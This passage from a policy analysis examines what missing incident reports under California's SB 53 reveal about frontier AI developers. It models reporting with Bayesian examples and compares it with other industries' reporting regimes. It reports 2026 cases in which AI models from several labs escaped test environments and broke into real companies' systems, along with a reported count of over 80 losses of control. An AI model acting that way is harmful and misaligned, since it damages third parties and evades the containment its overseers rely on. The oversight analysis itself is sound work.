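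An OES spokesperson later defended the law to Mission Local, saying that it was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That justifies having a threshold, since OES would learn little about AI risk from a report of every stolen password. It does not explain why the July breach, which was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident, fell below that threshold. Snow had told the hearing that the summer's incidents were different because no human had directed the intrusions, and the Act's opening findings list both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophic risk.

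Bauer-Kahan was more doubtful about the law, telling the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The remark followed a comment that no company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took these to be the thresholds for reporting an incident. But Bauer-Kahan later used the same word for levels of computing power and spending, so the comment may have been about which companies the law covers.

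Developers also have to decide whether the model involved counts as a frontier model. Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. If that model fell below SB 53's computing threshold, Anthropic had no duty to report what the model did, however serious the consequences. The law only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

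Nobody routinely checks a developer's decision not to report an event, and SB 53 contains no procedure for ruling on unreported events. Cal OES's reporting page links to the law but gives no guidance on which events qualify. The Department of Technology's annual review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". A court could settle what that term means, but only if the Attorney General learned of an unreported event some other way and sued over it. The state's November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

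Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving the government the power to verify what they claim. A developer that decides an incident isn't reportable makes no claim to OES about it, so OES has nothing to verify.

After the summer's incidents, OES briefed developers on their reporting duties and, according to Snow, was still evaluating the thresholds. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has called for a stronger law, including mandatory monitoring for serious incidents during development. But agreeing on a definition can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

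### What a silent developer may have decided

Because the definition excludes many serious events, a developer can have a serious event and legally not report it. If OES receives no reports from a developer, it can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer decided that what happened didn't count.

Suppose that 30 of 100 developers each have one serious event in a year, and that they detect every one. Three of the events clearly meet the legal definition, 12 arguably do, and 15 clearly don't. Developers report all three clear cases and three of the arguable ones. The 94 silent developers then consist of:

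- 70 that had no serious event
- 15 that had one the law clearly didn't cover
- 9 that had an arguable case and decided against reporting it

The chance that a developer with no incident reports had a serious event is 24 in 94, or about 26%, down from 30% before anyone looked at the file. For serious events as a whole, j is only 0.2. No developer in the example has knowingly hidden a reportable incident. If developers had reported all 12 arguable cases, the chance would have fallen to about 18%.

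A vague standard can lower j even when every developer acts in good faith. If ten events each have a 40% chance of being legally reportable, developers that report only events more likely than not to qualify will report none, although on average four should have been reported. Self-interest can lower j further, since the people who decide whether an event showed "materially increased" risk may include those who designed the test or approved the model.

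Bastians and Herbosch found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to the European AI Office. They suggest that uncertainty about what the law required may be part of the reason.

A vague rule also makes it hard to tell how low j is. A narrow but precise rule can have a low j too, but if the law required a report only after 50 deaths, everyone would know that silence gave no information about near misses. Under a vague rule, the regulator has to guess how developers interpret it, and the number of reports doesn't help much with that. Each row below describes 100 developers that detect everything, have at most one serious event each, and file six reports in total.

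| Developers with a serious event | Share they report (j) | Reports filed | Chance that a silent developer had a serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 0% |
| 12 | 50% | 6 | 6% |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | 26% |
| 60 | 10% | 6 | 57% |

OES would see the same six reports whether the silent developers had no serious events or most of them had one. To tell these cases apart, it would need to know about some of the events that developers chose not to report.

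Comparing developers is risky for the same reason. If two developers have identical near misses and only the more cautious one reports, that developer will look more dangerous. If the regulator then investigated only the developer that reported, it would encourage both to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

### When companies report too much

Discretion can also lead companies to report. In the United States, publicly traded companies use Form 8-K, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to tell investors about important events. In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the rule as adopted, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and must file within four business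 days of deciding that it is. The company makes this judgment itself, much as an AI developer does under SB 53.

Soon after the rule took effect in December 2023, some companies began filing before they had decided whether an incident was material. In January 2024, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to disclose that state-backed hackers had got into employees' email accounts. It said it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing a few days later.

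On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, responded by encouraging companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. They could disclose other incidents under Item 8.01, which covers events that a company chooses to announce. Gerding was concerned that investors would confuse material and immaterial incidents reported under the same item, and said he was not trying to discourage voluntary disclosure.

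Over-reporting of this kind makes reports less informative, but it only slightly weakens silence as evidence that no qualifying incident occurred. Suppose a company with a qualifying incident has a 90% chance of filing, and one without has a 20% chance of filing anyway. If the probability of a qualifying incident starts at 50%, silence lowers it to about 11%, compared with 9% if nobody filed unnecessarily. A filing raises it to about 82%, rather than 100%. Gerding's solution keeps the cautious filings but puts them under a separate heading. SB 53 has no separate heading for incidents that a developer is unsure about.

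Listed companies have stronger reasons than AI developers to report when in doubt. Investors may sue a company that kept quiet about a breach, and the SEC may penalize it. In 2018 Altaba, formerly known as Yahoo, agreed to pay a $35 million SEC penalty for failing to disclose a huge data breach to investors. That is 35 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Microsoft could also file while stating that it hadn't decided whether its incident was material, whereas California asks developers to explain on its form why an incident qualifies.

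OES could check whether AI developers report doubtful cases by counting the reports that turned out not to meet the definition. If there were many, developers would probably be reporting when in doubt, and the absence of reports from other developers would be stronger evidence that they had nothing to report. If every report concerned an obvious case, OES would have reason to suspect that developers were not reporting the doubtful ones.

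## What do rivals' reports say about a developer that stays silent?

OES can't tell from one developer's file how that developer handles doubtful cases, but it can compare the file with what other developers have disclosed. A rival's disclosure raises the prior, because trouble at one company makes the same trouble at a similar company more likely. It also raises r, because other developers may now search their own records and will find it harder to keep quiet about anything they find. The higher prior makes it more likely that a silent developer has had an incident, while the higher r makes it less likely.

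### From 10% to 80%

Rivals' reports most raise the prior probability that a silent developer has had an incident when the developers' incidents could share a cause. Suppose several developers buy tests from the same contractor, and there is a 10% chance that the contractor has set up its test environment wrongly. Each client has an 80% chance of an incident if the setup is wrong, and a 2% chance of one from some other cause if it is right. Before any reports, each client has about a 10% chance of having had an incident.

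If one client then reports an incident in that environment, the chance that the environment is faulty rises from 10% to about 82%, and the chance that any other client has had an incident rises to about 66%. A second client's report makes the fault almost certain and raises the chance for the remaining clients to about 80%. A third report barely changes that figure, because a client's chance of an incident is only 80% even if the environment is certain to be faulty. The chance for a developer that never used the contractor stays at 2% throughout.

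Suppose a client has said nothing and r is 0.3. Its silence lowers the original prior of 10% to about 7%, and would lower a prior of 80% to about 74%. The silence is equally strong evidence in both cases, since it multiplies the odds by 0.7, but a regulator who was comfortable with an estimate of 7% should not be comfortable with 74%.

In practice, r would probably not stay at 0.3. Suppose the developer originally had a 40% chance of detecting an incident and a 75% chance of reporting one it detected, which gives r = 0.3. If the contractor then tells its clients which tests went wrong, the chance of detection might rise to 95%, raising r to about 0.71. Silence would then lower the estimate from 80% to about 53%, a much bigger drop than at r = 0.3. But r would have to reach about 0.97 for silence to bring the estimate back down to 10%.

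The contractor's warning also changes the likely explanation for the silence. Before the warning, a silent developer that had an incident was six times as likely to be unaware of it as to be withholding it. After the warning, it is nearly five times as likely to be withholding it as to be unaware of it, so continued silence is harder to excuse.

### Five announcements in nine weeks

In the summer of 2026, five companies announced break-ins by AI models, one after another.

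| Date | Company | What came before the announcement | Did the break-in happen in Irregular's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | It detected the intrusion itself | No |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | No |
| July 30 | Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement, then a search of old records | Yes |
| August 5 | Meta | A press report | Yes |
| September 18 | Google | A press report | Yes |

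Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system but didn't name a developer. The company had not determined which model was responsible, or even whether it was one that anyone could download and run, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. For five days, readers had reason to think an incident slightly more likely at every developer with a capable enough model, but they couldn't distinguish OpenAI's silence from any other developer's.

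OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, as The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also reports. On July 27, Anthropic passed its findings to its testing contractor, Irregular, which hadn't known about the open internet connection. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July, so its warnings to Meta and Google probably resulted from Anthropic's search. If so, Hugging Face's decision to publish led other developers to learn, in about two weeks, of break-ins that didn't involve Hugging Face.

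Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company's service during a test that Irregular ran, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, credits the news site The Information with reporting it first. Meta said it was still investigating and promised "a full retrospective". Meta had probably known for only about a week, so it may have intended to publish anyway.

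Google took much longer. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, and that Google confirmed this on September 18, just after The Wall Street Journal published the story.

Of the four developers, only Anthropic made its first announcement before a victim or a journalist had made the incident public. This sample is a poor basis for estimating r for voluntary public disclosure. The resulting figure of about one in four leaves out developers that had an incident and are still silent, and including any such developer would lower the figure. It also counts Meta as having disclosed only under pressure, which may be unfair.

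### One fault or four?

An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and later told Sabin that Google's involved the same security issues. OpenAI also had an incident in Irregular's tests, which McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, distinguishes from the Hugging Face breach. By Irregular's account, all four developers' incidents involved the same issue.

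Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the shared vendor changes what the incidents show. Four labs independently losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is evidence about how labs manage suppliers. The difference affects which silent developers a regulator should worry about. Four independent failures would be a reason to suspect every frontier developer. A single fault at Irregular is a strong reason to suspect its other clients, but a weak reason to suspect a developer that tests its models elsewhere.

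Irregular's mistake gives some reason, though a weak one, for concern about a developer that stays silent. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Other developers could easily have had a similar misunderstanding with other contractors. The Hugging Face breach didn't depend on Irregular's mistake, so it is a separate reason for concern about any developer that tests equally capable models.

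The suspicion is also weaker for later tests, because Irregular had stopped giving models any internet connection during its tests by early August, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Clients that have reported nothing are therefore much more likely to have had an incident of this kind in May 2026 than in September.

### Why bad news comes in clusters

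Economists studied runs of announcements like this long before AI developers made any. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) opens with cases in which one firm's disclosure seemed to prompt others. After Citibank announced how much of its Third World lending was in default, many other large banks did the same. After Chambers Development wrote off money it had spent on waste disposal arrangements, other waste management firms made similar write-offs. The paper also mentions insurers that disclosed, one after another, what they might owe for hurricanes Hugo and Andrew. The insurers' case is the closest parallel to Irregular, because a single event affected many companies and outsiders could guess roughly which ones.

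Their explanation builds on Dye's earlier point that a manager can get away with silence when investors don't know whether the manager has any information. Firms in the same industry often learn things at about the same time. When one bank publishes its losses, investors conclude that other banks have probably worked out theirs too, and stop accepting "we don't know yet" as a reason for silence.

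For example, in the market used earlier to explain Dye's model, 75% of sellers knew the quality of their items. Those whose items were worth less than one third stayed silent, and buyers paid every silent seller one third. Suppose one seller's disclosure convinces buyers that 96% of sellers know. The cut-off and the price for silent sellers both fall to one sixth. Sellers who know their items are worth between one sixth and one third now do better by disclosing this, although nobody has learned anything new about those items.

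*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) also considers when firms disclose. In its model, a manager may have private information that is correlated with news the public will receive later, such as news about market conditions. Investors don't know whether the manager has learned anything, or when. Firms wait because they can't take back a disclosure, and a firm that discloses early gives up the chance that good public news would have raised its share price more if it had stayed quiet. There can even be a "blackout" before the public news, when no firm volunteers anything, as Acharya explains in a summary of the paper.

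If the public news is bad enough, investors value silent firms less too. A firm whose results are poor, but better than investors now fear, then gains by publishing them at once. Good public news has the opposite effect, because it raises the share prices of silent firms and lets those with bad results keep them hidden. This fits the evidence Acharya describes that earnings warnings cluster in time and good announcements don't.

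The clustering appears only if firms could have disclosed before the public news arrived. Roughly, if they couldn't, good news would bring as many announcements as bad news, because firms would tend to have good results to announce. When firms can disclose early, those with the best results have already done so, so few are left to announce anything after good news.

A similar calculation could apply to AI developers, because break-ins vary in how serious they are. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in business if customers were certain it had had a break-in but knew no details, and proportionately less if they were unsure. Its break-in was minor, and publishing the details would limit the loss to $4 million. While customers put the chance of a break-in at 7%, silence costs $0.7 million, so the developer keeps quiet. Once rivals' disclosures have raised their estimate to 74%, silence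 costs $7.4 million and publishing is cheaper. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the breaches had eroded trust in frontier models, a loss that silent developers may share.

### Where the models don't fit

In both accounting models, firms with good news can prove it, but a developer with no incident can't prove that it had none, however many of its rivals have reported incidents. When a cluster of disclosures ends in those models, the firms that are still silent either know nothing or have very bad news. Silent AI developers also include every developer that had no incident, so a regulator shouldn't assume that they are hiding serious incidents.

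The models also assume that a firm receives information without searching for it, so a rival's announcement affects only whether the firm releases what it already has. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo*, an article about the 2011 research, describes executives who use hard times to "confess" earnings warnings they have been withholding. Anthropic says it had no incidents to report when OpenAI made its announcement because it hadn't yet looked for any. A run of announcements can therefore mean that developers were hiding incidents, or that one developer's announcement prompted the others to search. Investigators would need to know when each company learned of its incident, because the announcement dates look the same either way.

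In the models, managers also care about the share price. A break-in during a test would barely affect the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, because investors have far larger things to consider. Lawyers at a company of that size may worry more about investigations, and many had just followed OpenAI's disclosure. So although a rival's disclosure can raise r, it can also lower r if other developers see the discloser get into trouble.

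### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google's behavior is the hardest to explain with these models, which predict that a firm whose news is better than people fear will publish it soon after bad news about its rivals. Irregular informed Google in late July, and three competitors had made announcements by August 5. Google thought its own news was comparatively good, yet it published nothing for another six weeks.

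Google told the New York Times that Gemini had stopped itself appropriately, so there had been no "model misalignment" and no need to tell the wider public about the hacks, according to McKay. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reports that Google felt the hacks didn't require public disclosure. Google says it did notify the affected organisations, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), and McKay writes that it reportedly told the federal government too.

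Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that Google seemed to be trying "to hide behind the norms" of vulnerability disclosure. Under those norms, someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it and says nothing publicly until they have, which protects users in the meantime. That is a weaker reason for silence about a model that has already broken into three companies, especially after Anthropic and Meta had described the same fault and Irregular had said it was closed.

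Google's own reason has some merit. A model that stops when it realises its target is real has behaved better than one that carries on, as one of Anthropic's models did. But Gemini stopped only after it had got into the companies' systems, when containment had already failed. The claim that it stopped for the right reason is also hard to check. McKay points out that outsiders can almost never verify an AI model's account of its own actions, and asks why, if Gemini recognised its mistake in May, researchers took until midsummer to notice or tell Google.

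The explanation helps in interpreting Google's silence in future. If the company publishes only what it considers misalignment, then r is close to 0 for break-ins that it attributes to something else, and its public silence is no evidence against them. An observer in early September who knew that Google used Irregular and put the chance of a break-in at 80% would have stayed at 80% if they had also known Google's policy. With an r of 0.3, they would have lowered their estimate to 74%. If they had assumed that a company like Google would almost certainly have said something, with an r of 0.9, they would have lowered it to 29%, which is far too low.

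### When developers aren't comparable

A rival's report should raise the prior more when the two developers are more alike. Exposure can differ widely even between clients of the same contractor. At the rate in Anthropic's review, about one break-in for every 23,500 test runs, a developer that had done 10,000 similar runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in, and a developer that had done 100,000 would have about a 99% chance. These figures are rough because the break-ins were not spread evenly across Anthropic's tests, but they show that a silent client with a small testing programme could well have had no break-ins.

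An outsider may not know how many tests a developer runs, or who runs them. If nobody outside Google had known that it used Irregular, the public would have had no particular reason to suspect Google in August. A regulator could ask each developer for a list of its testing contractors. If a contractor then turned out to have made a mistake, the regulator would know which developers to suspect more.

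All five announcements were public statements, and none shows that anyone filed a report under SB 53. By California's reading, even the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. Another developer with a similar break-in would probably not have had to report it either, so the lack of a report from that developer at OES would be almost no evidence that the break-in hadn't happened. The 74% in the example is the chance that the silent developer had a break-in like those at its rivals. The chance that it had a critical safety incident could be far lower, because most such break-ins may not qualify.

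When developers file reports, OES can make comparisons that the public can't. If two clients of one contractor report the same fault, OES can ask a third client why it has reported nothing. The public would see at most a total in the annual summary, which wouldn't show that the incidents had a common cause or which other developers it might have affected.

Confidentiality also hides the reports from other developers. Anthropic started searching because OpenAI made a public announcement. If OpenAI had told only OES, and OES had kept the facts confidential, Anthropic would have had no reason to start searching on July 23, and Irregular's other clients might have gone on testing with the connection open. A confidential report can raise r only if somebody passes the warning on, though it can raise the regulator's prior for a rival either way.

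## What have other industries learned from organisations that report little or nothing?

AI incident laws are too new for anyone to have measured r, so the values used so far have been illustrative. Older reporting systems give a better idea of how large r can be, because researchers have compared the reports with other evidence of what happened. In most of these systems, low numbers of reports had causes other than safety. These causes differed by industry, and not all of them apply to a handful of AI developers.

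### The UK expected 1,348 incidents a year and heard about 13

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require British operators of essential services, in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health, to tell a regulator about incidents that exceed set thresholds. Some online service providers have a similar duty. When officials estimated the cost of the rules in 2018, they assumed 1,348 incidents a year. The UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, completed in March 2022, counts 13 reports in 2019 and 12 in 2020. Its survey figures imply that the rules covered nearly 600 organisations, so at least 97% of them reported nothing in each of those years.

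If the forecast had been right, r would have been about 1%. But such forecasts can be badly wrong, and the review lacked the data to establish how many incidents had occurred. The review attributed the low count to the definition of a reportable incident, which may have let organisations leave out important ones, rather than to good security. Paperwork is an unlikely explanation, since the review estimated that incident reporting cost all the organisations combined £986 a year. Some organisations seemed reluctant to report in case it led to a fine, which may also have lowered the count, although reporting an incident is not in itself grounds for a fine.

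Ofcom, the communications regulator, found the same fault in its own reporting thresholds, which had barely changed since May 2018. Its *NIS guidance updates* proposes lowering them because they excluded several incidents between 2020 and 2022 that could have seriously disrupted essential services. Ofcom must have learned of those incidents some other way, since operators didn't have to report them.

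Voluntary reporting is one such way, but companies differ in how willing they are to do it. In the review's survey, 45% of operators of essential services said they had become more likely to tell their regulator about incidents below the threshold. Only one of the 13 digital service providers that answered said the same, though 13 is a tiny sample and only 14% of all the organisations replied. AI developers probably have more in common with the digital service providers.

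In the UK, the main weakness was in deciding whether an incident had to be reported, and California has almost the same problem. An organisation could notice a serious incident, apply the rule correctly and have nothing to file, as OpenAI did on the state's reading of the July breach. Another British problem applies less to California. Seven of the 13 digital service providers said it wasn't easy to tell that the rules applied to them, and a company that doesn't know it has a duty to report won't report anything. The few companies that can afford to train frontier models should know that the law covers them, unless they are close to the computing threshold.

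### Cyberattacks that companies hid from investors

A better threshold doesn't help if companies know about an incident and keep quiet. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) looked for this among listed American companies, which had to disclose cyberattacks that materially damaged their business. Nobody can count attacks that stay hidden, so the researchers studied 276 that had come to light between 2010 and 2015. For each one, they compared the date the company learned of the attack, which companies often reveal afterwards, with the date it was exposed by an outsider, such as a customer or the hackers themselves. They classed an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days before the exposure and had not disclosed it.

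| Type of attack | Number | Average severity (0 to 10) | Share price after three days | Share price after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | 4.32 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then exposed | 47 | 4.92 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Exposed, but immaterial according to the company | 86 | 3.08 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Share prices fell about five times as far in the month after a withheld attack became public as in the month after a company disclosed one. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the more severe. The share prices support this better than the severity scores, since 4.92 isn't far above 4.32 and the difference is only weakly significant. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, which the researchers acknowledge and try to allow for.

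They used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company will disclose an attack. In the model, investors mark down a silent company's shares by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks, which is 3.56%. A company discloses only if its own damage is smaller than that markdown. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the markdown, the markdown is twice the average disclosed damage of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%, so companies start to disclose when investors think there is a 40% chance of a hidden attack. The estimate is rough, because the 0.72% fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

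The 47 withheld attacks are a minimum, because the study has no record of attacks that nobody exposed. If outsiders exposed half of all withheld attacks, there were 94, and companies disclosed about 60% of the attacks that they knew about and didn't dismiss as immaterial. If outsiders exposed only one in ten, there were 470, and companies disclosed about 23%. Both percentages estimate f, the filing link, and the data can't show which is closer to the truth.

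*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by the same researchers, suggests that companies probably stayed silent because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. AI developers have similar worries. Scrutiny also seems to matter. Companies that withheld an attack were followed by about 10 financial analysts on average, compared with 14 for those that disclosed one. They had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. The best-known AI developers attract far more attention than most listed companies, so the study may be a better guide to lesser-known developers.

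Under the two-day rule, Google would count as having withheld its models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, and Meta probably would too. Amir and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that requires at least 14 days of silence, under which only Google would count. But Google said its incident didn't call for public disclosure, and the researchers put attacks that companies described as immaterial in a separate group.

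Outsiders exposed 133 of the attacks in the study before the company had disclosed them, and 86 of those, or about 65%, were immaterial according to the company. In 30 of the 86 cases the company ignored the news, which the researchers counted as a claim of immateriality. These 86 cases are the study's closest example of silence that reflected real safety. The claims seem to have been mostly right, since the attacks scored low for severity and share prices didn't measurably fall. However, these were also the largest companies, worth about $85 billion on average. A data theft that barely affects such a company's investors may still be serious for the people whose data was stolen. An AI regulator is concerned with harm to the public, so it can't take much comfort from knowing that an incident was too small to affect a developer's finances.

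### Medical device reports that arrived late

American regulations require makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning of them. BMJ Group's announcement *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a 2025 study of 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later than that. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The announcement says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes the ones without valid dates. The study showed that about 600,000 were late.

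All of these reports eventually arrived, so the study shows how late a report can be. Among the reports with valid dates, the FDA had received 84% within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event and 89% within 180 days. An official who checked the database after six months would still have been missing about one in nine of the reports that eventually came. The share of events missing from the database was probably larger, because the data can't include events that nobody reported.

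Manufacturers filed about 7% of death reports late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports. This fits the idea that an absence of reports is better evidence against conspicuous events than against minor ones. The support is weak, though, because deaths are often reported as injuries or malfunctions, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

Some reports are late because the manufacturer did not recognise the problem sooner. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the manufacturers with the most late reports. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that they came from a retrospective review of 2 million service records, dating back to 2018, connected with an inspection in March 2020. The company said they were not customer complaints that it had been slow to pass on. If so, BD had the evidence in its files but had not recognised it. Philips seems to have had a different problem. Before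 it recalled more than 15 million breathing devices in 2021, it had accumulated thousands of reports of problems without notifying the FDA, according to an investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica.

BD's explanation closely resembles Anthropic's account of its own search in July 2026, except that an inspection prompted BD's search and a rival's announcement prompted Anthropic's.

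The percentages themselves don't apply to AI developers. Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the industry average describes few manufacturers. An average for a handful of AI developers would be even less useful, since one company's habits could determine it. A regulator would need to estimate r separately for each developer.

### Are hospitals that report less any safer?

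Researchers can test directly whether organisations that report less are safer when there are enough organisations to compare. Howell, Burns and colleagues did this for English hospital trusts, whose staff report errors and near misses to a national system, in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015). In 2011 the typical trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The researchers compared each trust's reporting rate with its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and found almost no correlation (−0.01). They cite a 2009 study by Hutchinson and colleagues, who also found no link between high reporting and poor outcomes and attributed this to how little hospitals were reporting at the time. The number of reports has since passed a million a year, and there is still no sign of a link.

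The reporting rate was more closely related to how staff felt about reporting. It was somewhat higher at trusts where staff said management encouraged reports and kept them confidential, and somewhat lower where they said management punished people involved in incidents. It had no significant correlation with whether staff said they had seen an incident in the past month, but it did correlate with whether they said they had reported one. These correlations were all weak, but they suggest that the number of reports depends more on willingness to report than on the number of incidents.

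The system also seems to have missed most of the harm. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' notes at one English hospital, which found that the reporting system had captured only 5% of the errors that hurt someone. A US government inquiry in 2012 found that the figure was 14% for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. One reason events went unreported was that staff didn't know which ones counted as harm. If r is 0.05, the lack of a report about a particular patient lowers the probability that the patient was harmed only from 50% to about 49%.

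One result hints that fewer reports can mean safer care. Trusts with more clinicians per bed filed fewer reports of harm, but their overall reporting rate, which includes near misses, was not significantly lower. Howell and colleagues suggest that patients may be safer when more clinicians are looking after them. That is plausible, because a general reluctance to report should also have reduced reports of near misses. But clinicians file fewer reports than other staff, so the result could partly reflect the mix of staff. According to the paper's abstract, trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims, which would suggest that trusts that report more are safer, but the paper's tables show no significant relationship between reports and claims.

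Errors in hospitals can go unreported because staff don't notice them, don't think they count, or are afraid to report them. Engineers at an AI company are in much the same position, and the developer can't report incidents that its staff don't pass on.

The comparison with hospitals fails because frontier AI developers probably have far fewer incidents to report. At the typical rate, a trust with 50,000 admissions a year would file more than 2,900 reports, so a year with none would show that its reporting had stopped working. A well-run frontier developer might expect less than one critical safety incident a year, so it could file no reports in a year whether or not its reporting works.

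### Deepwater Horizon's good record

Even an accurate record can mislead if it covers the wrong hazard. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of BP's Macondo well. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, both had low worker injury rates, which they measured and rewarded. Federal regulators had given both companies prizes for their safety programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). In the year of the disaster, Transocean paid its top managers bonuses for their safety record.

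The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill distinguishes occupational safety (keeping people safe) from process safety (the procedures for reducing risk more generally). A company can prevent falls and crushed fingers while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent a blowout. Donald Winter, who chaired the National Academy of Engineering's investigation, said that reducing workers' lost time was important but "really doesn't have much to do with system safety" (Insurance Journal, 2012).

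In the updating rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Suppose a rig with dangerous well control has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious injury, and a sound rig has a 92% chance. A year without a serious injury then multiplies the odds that the rig is dangerous by about 0.98, which lowers a 20% suspicion to just under 20%. Better injury reporting would barely change this, because even perfect detection, judgement and filing of injuries could provide almost no evidence about the risk of a blowout.

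Better evidence existed. Transocean recorded 121 well control events across 32 client companies in 2009 and classed 71 of them as kicks, in which oil or gas enters a well unexpectedly. On March 8, 2010, a kick at Macondo went unnoticed for 33 minutes. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP did not use its incident reporting system to find the underlying causes of the slow response. Six weeks after that kick, oil and gas flowed up the same well for almost an hour before the crew detected the flow.

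Routine tests were also falsely reassuring. The blowout preventer, a sea-floor device meant to seal the well in an emergency, had wiring faults in both of its backup control systems. Weekly tests missed these faults because they covered the parts that the crew used in daily drilling, and neither regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test the emergency system. Most of the major investigations reported before the final tests on the device were complete, or without all of the data, so a report that didn't mention a fault was little evidence that the device had been sound.

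This case applies to AI however many developers there are. Because most critical safety incidents must involve actual harm, an empty OES file is much like a good injury record. It may be accurate about harm and still give little indication of how often a developer loses control of its models. The count of more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly gave California's investigators is closer to Transocean's tally of well control events, and would be more useful to a regulator judging the chance of a disaster.

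## How far should a regulator's view move when no reports arrive?

The updating rule for a single incident needs a value for r, the probability that an incident gets reported. In other industries r has ranged from about 1% to well over half, and OES doesn't know where a particular AI developer falls in that range. When no reports arrive, OES therefore has to update its estimates of both how often the developer has incidents and how reliably it reports them.

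### Four kinds of developer

Suppose a developer is either safe, averaging 0.5 incidents a year, or risky, averaging 2. It is also either diligent, with an r of 0.8, or lax, with an r of 0.1. The regulator starts by treating the four combinations as equally likely. All these inputs are illustrative.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of a year without any is e^(−rate), where e is about 2.718. Only a fraction r of incidents produce a report, so

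chance of a silent year = e^(−rate × r)

A risky and diligent developer, for example, files an average of 1.6 reports a year, so its chance of filing none in a given year is e^(−1.6), or 0.20. To update its view, the regulator divides each type's chance of a year without reports by 2.64, the total for all four types.

| Type | Chance of a silent year | Probability at the start | After one silent year | After two |
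|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and diligent | 0.67 | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Safe and lax | 0.95 | 25% | 36% | 44% |
| Risky and diligent | 0.20 | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Risky and lax | 0.82 | 25% | 31% | 32% |

The regulator learns more from the absence of reports about the developer's reporting than about its safety. After one year without reports, the probability that the developer is risky falls from 50% to about 39%, while the probability that it is lax about reporting rises from 50% to about 67%. After two years, these probabilities are about 34% and 76%.

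A lax developer usually has no reports on file, whether or not it is safe. An absence of reports comes close to ruling out only a developer that is both risky and diligent. A regulator who receives no reports should therefore think it less likely that the developer is risky, but also less likely that it is diligent.

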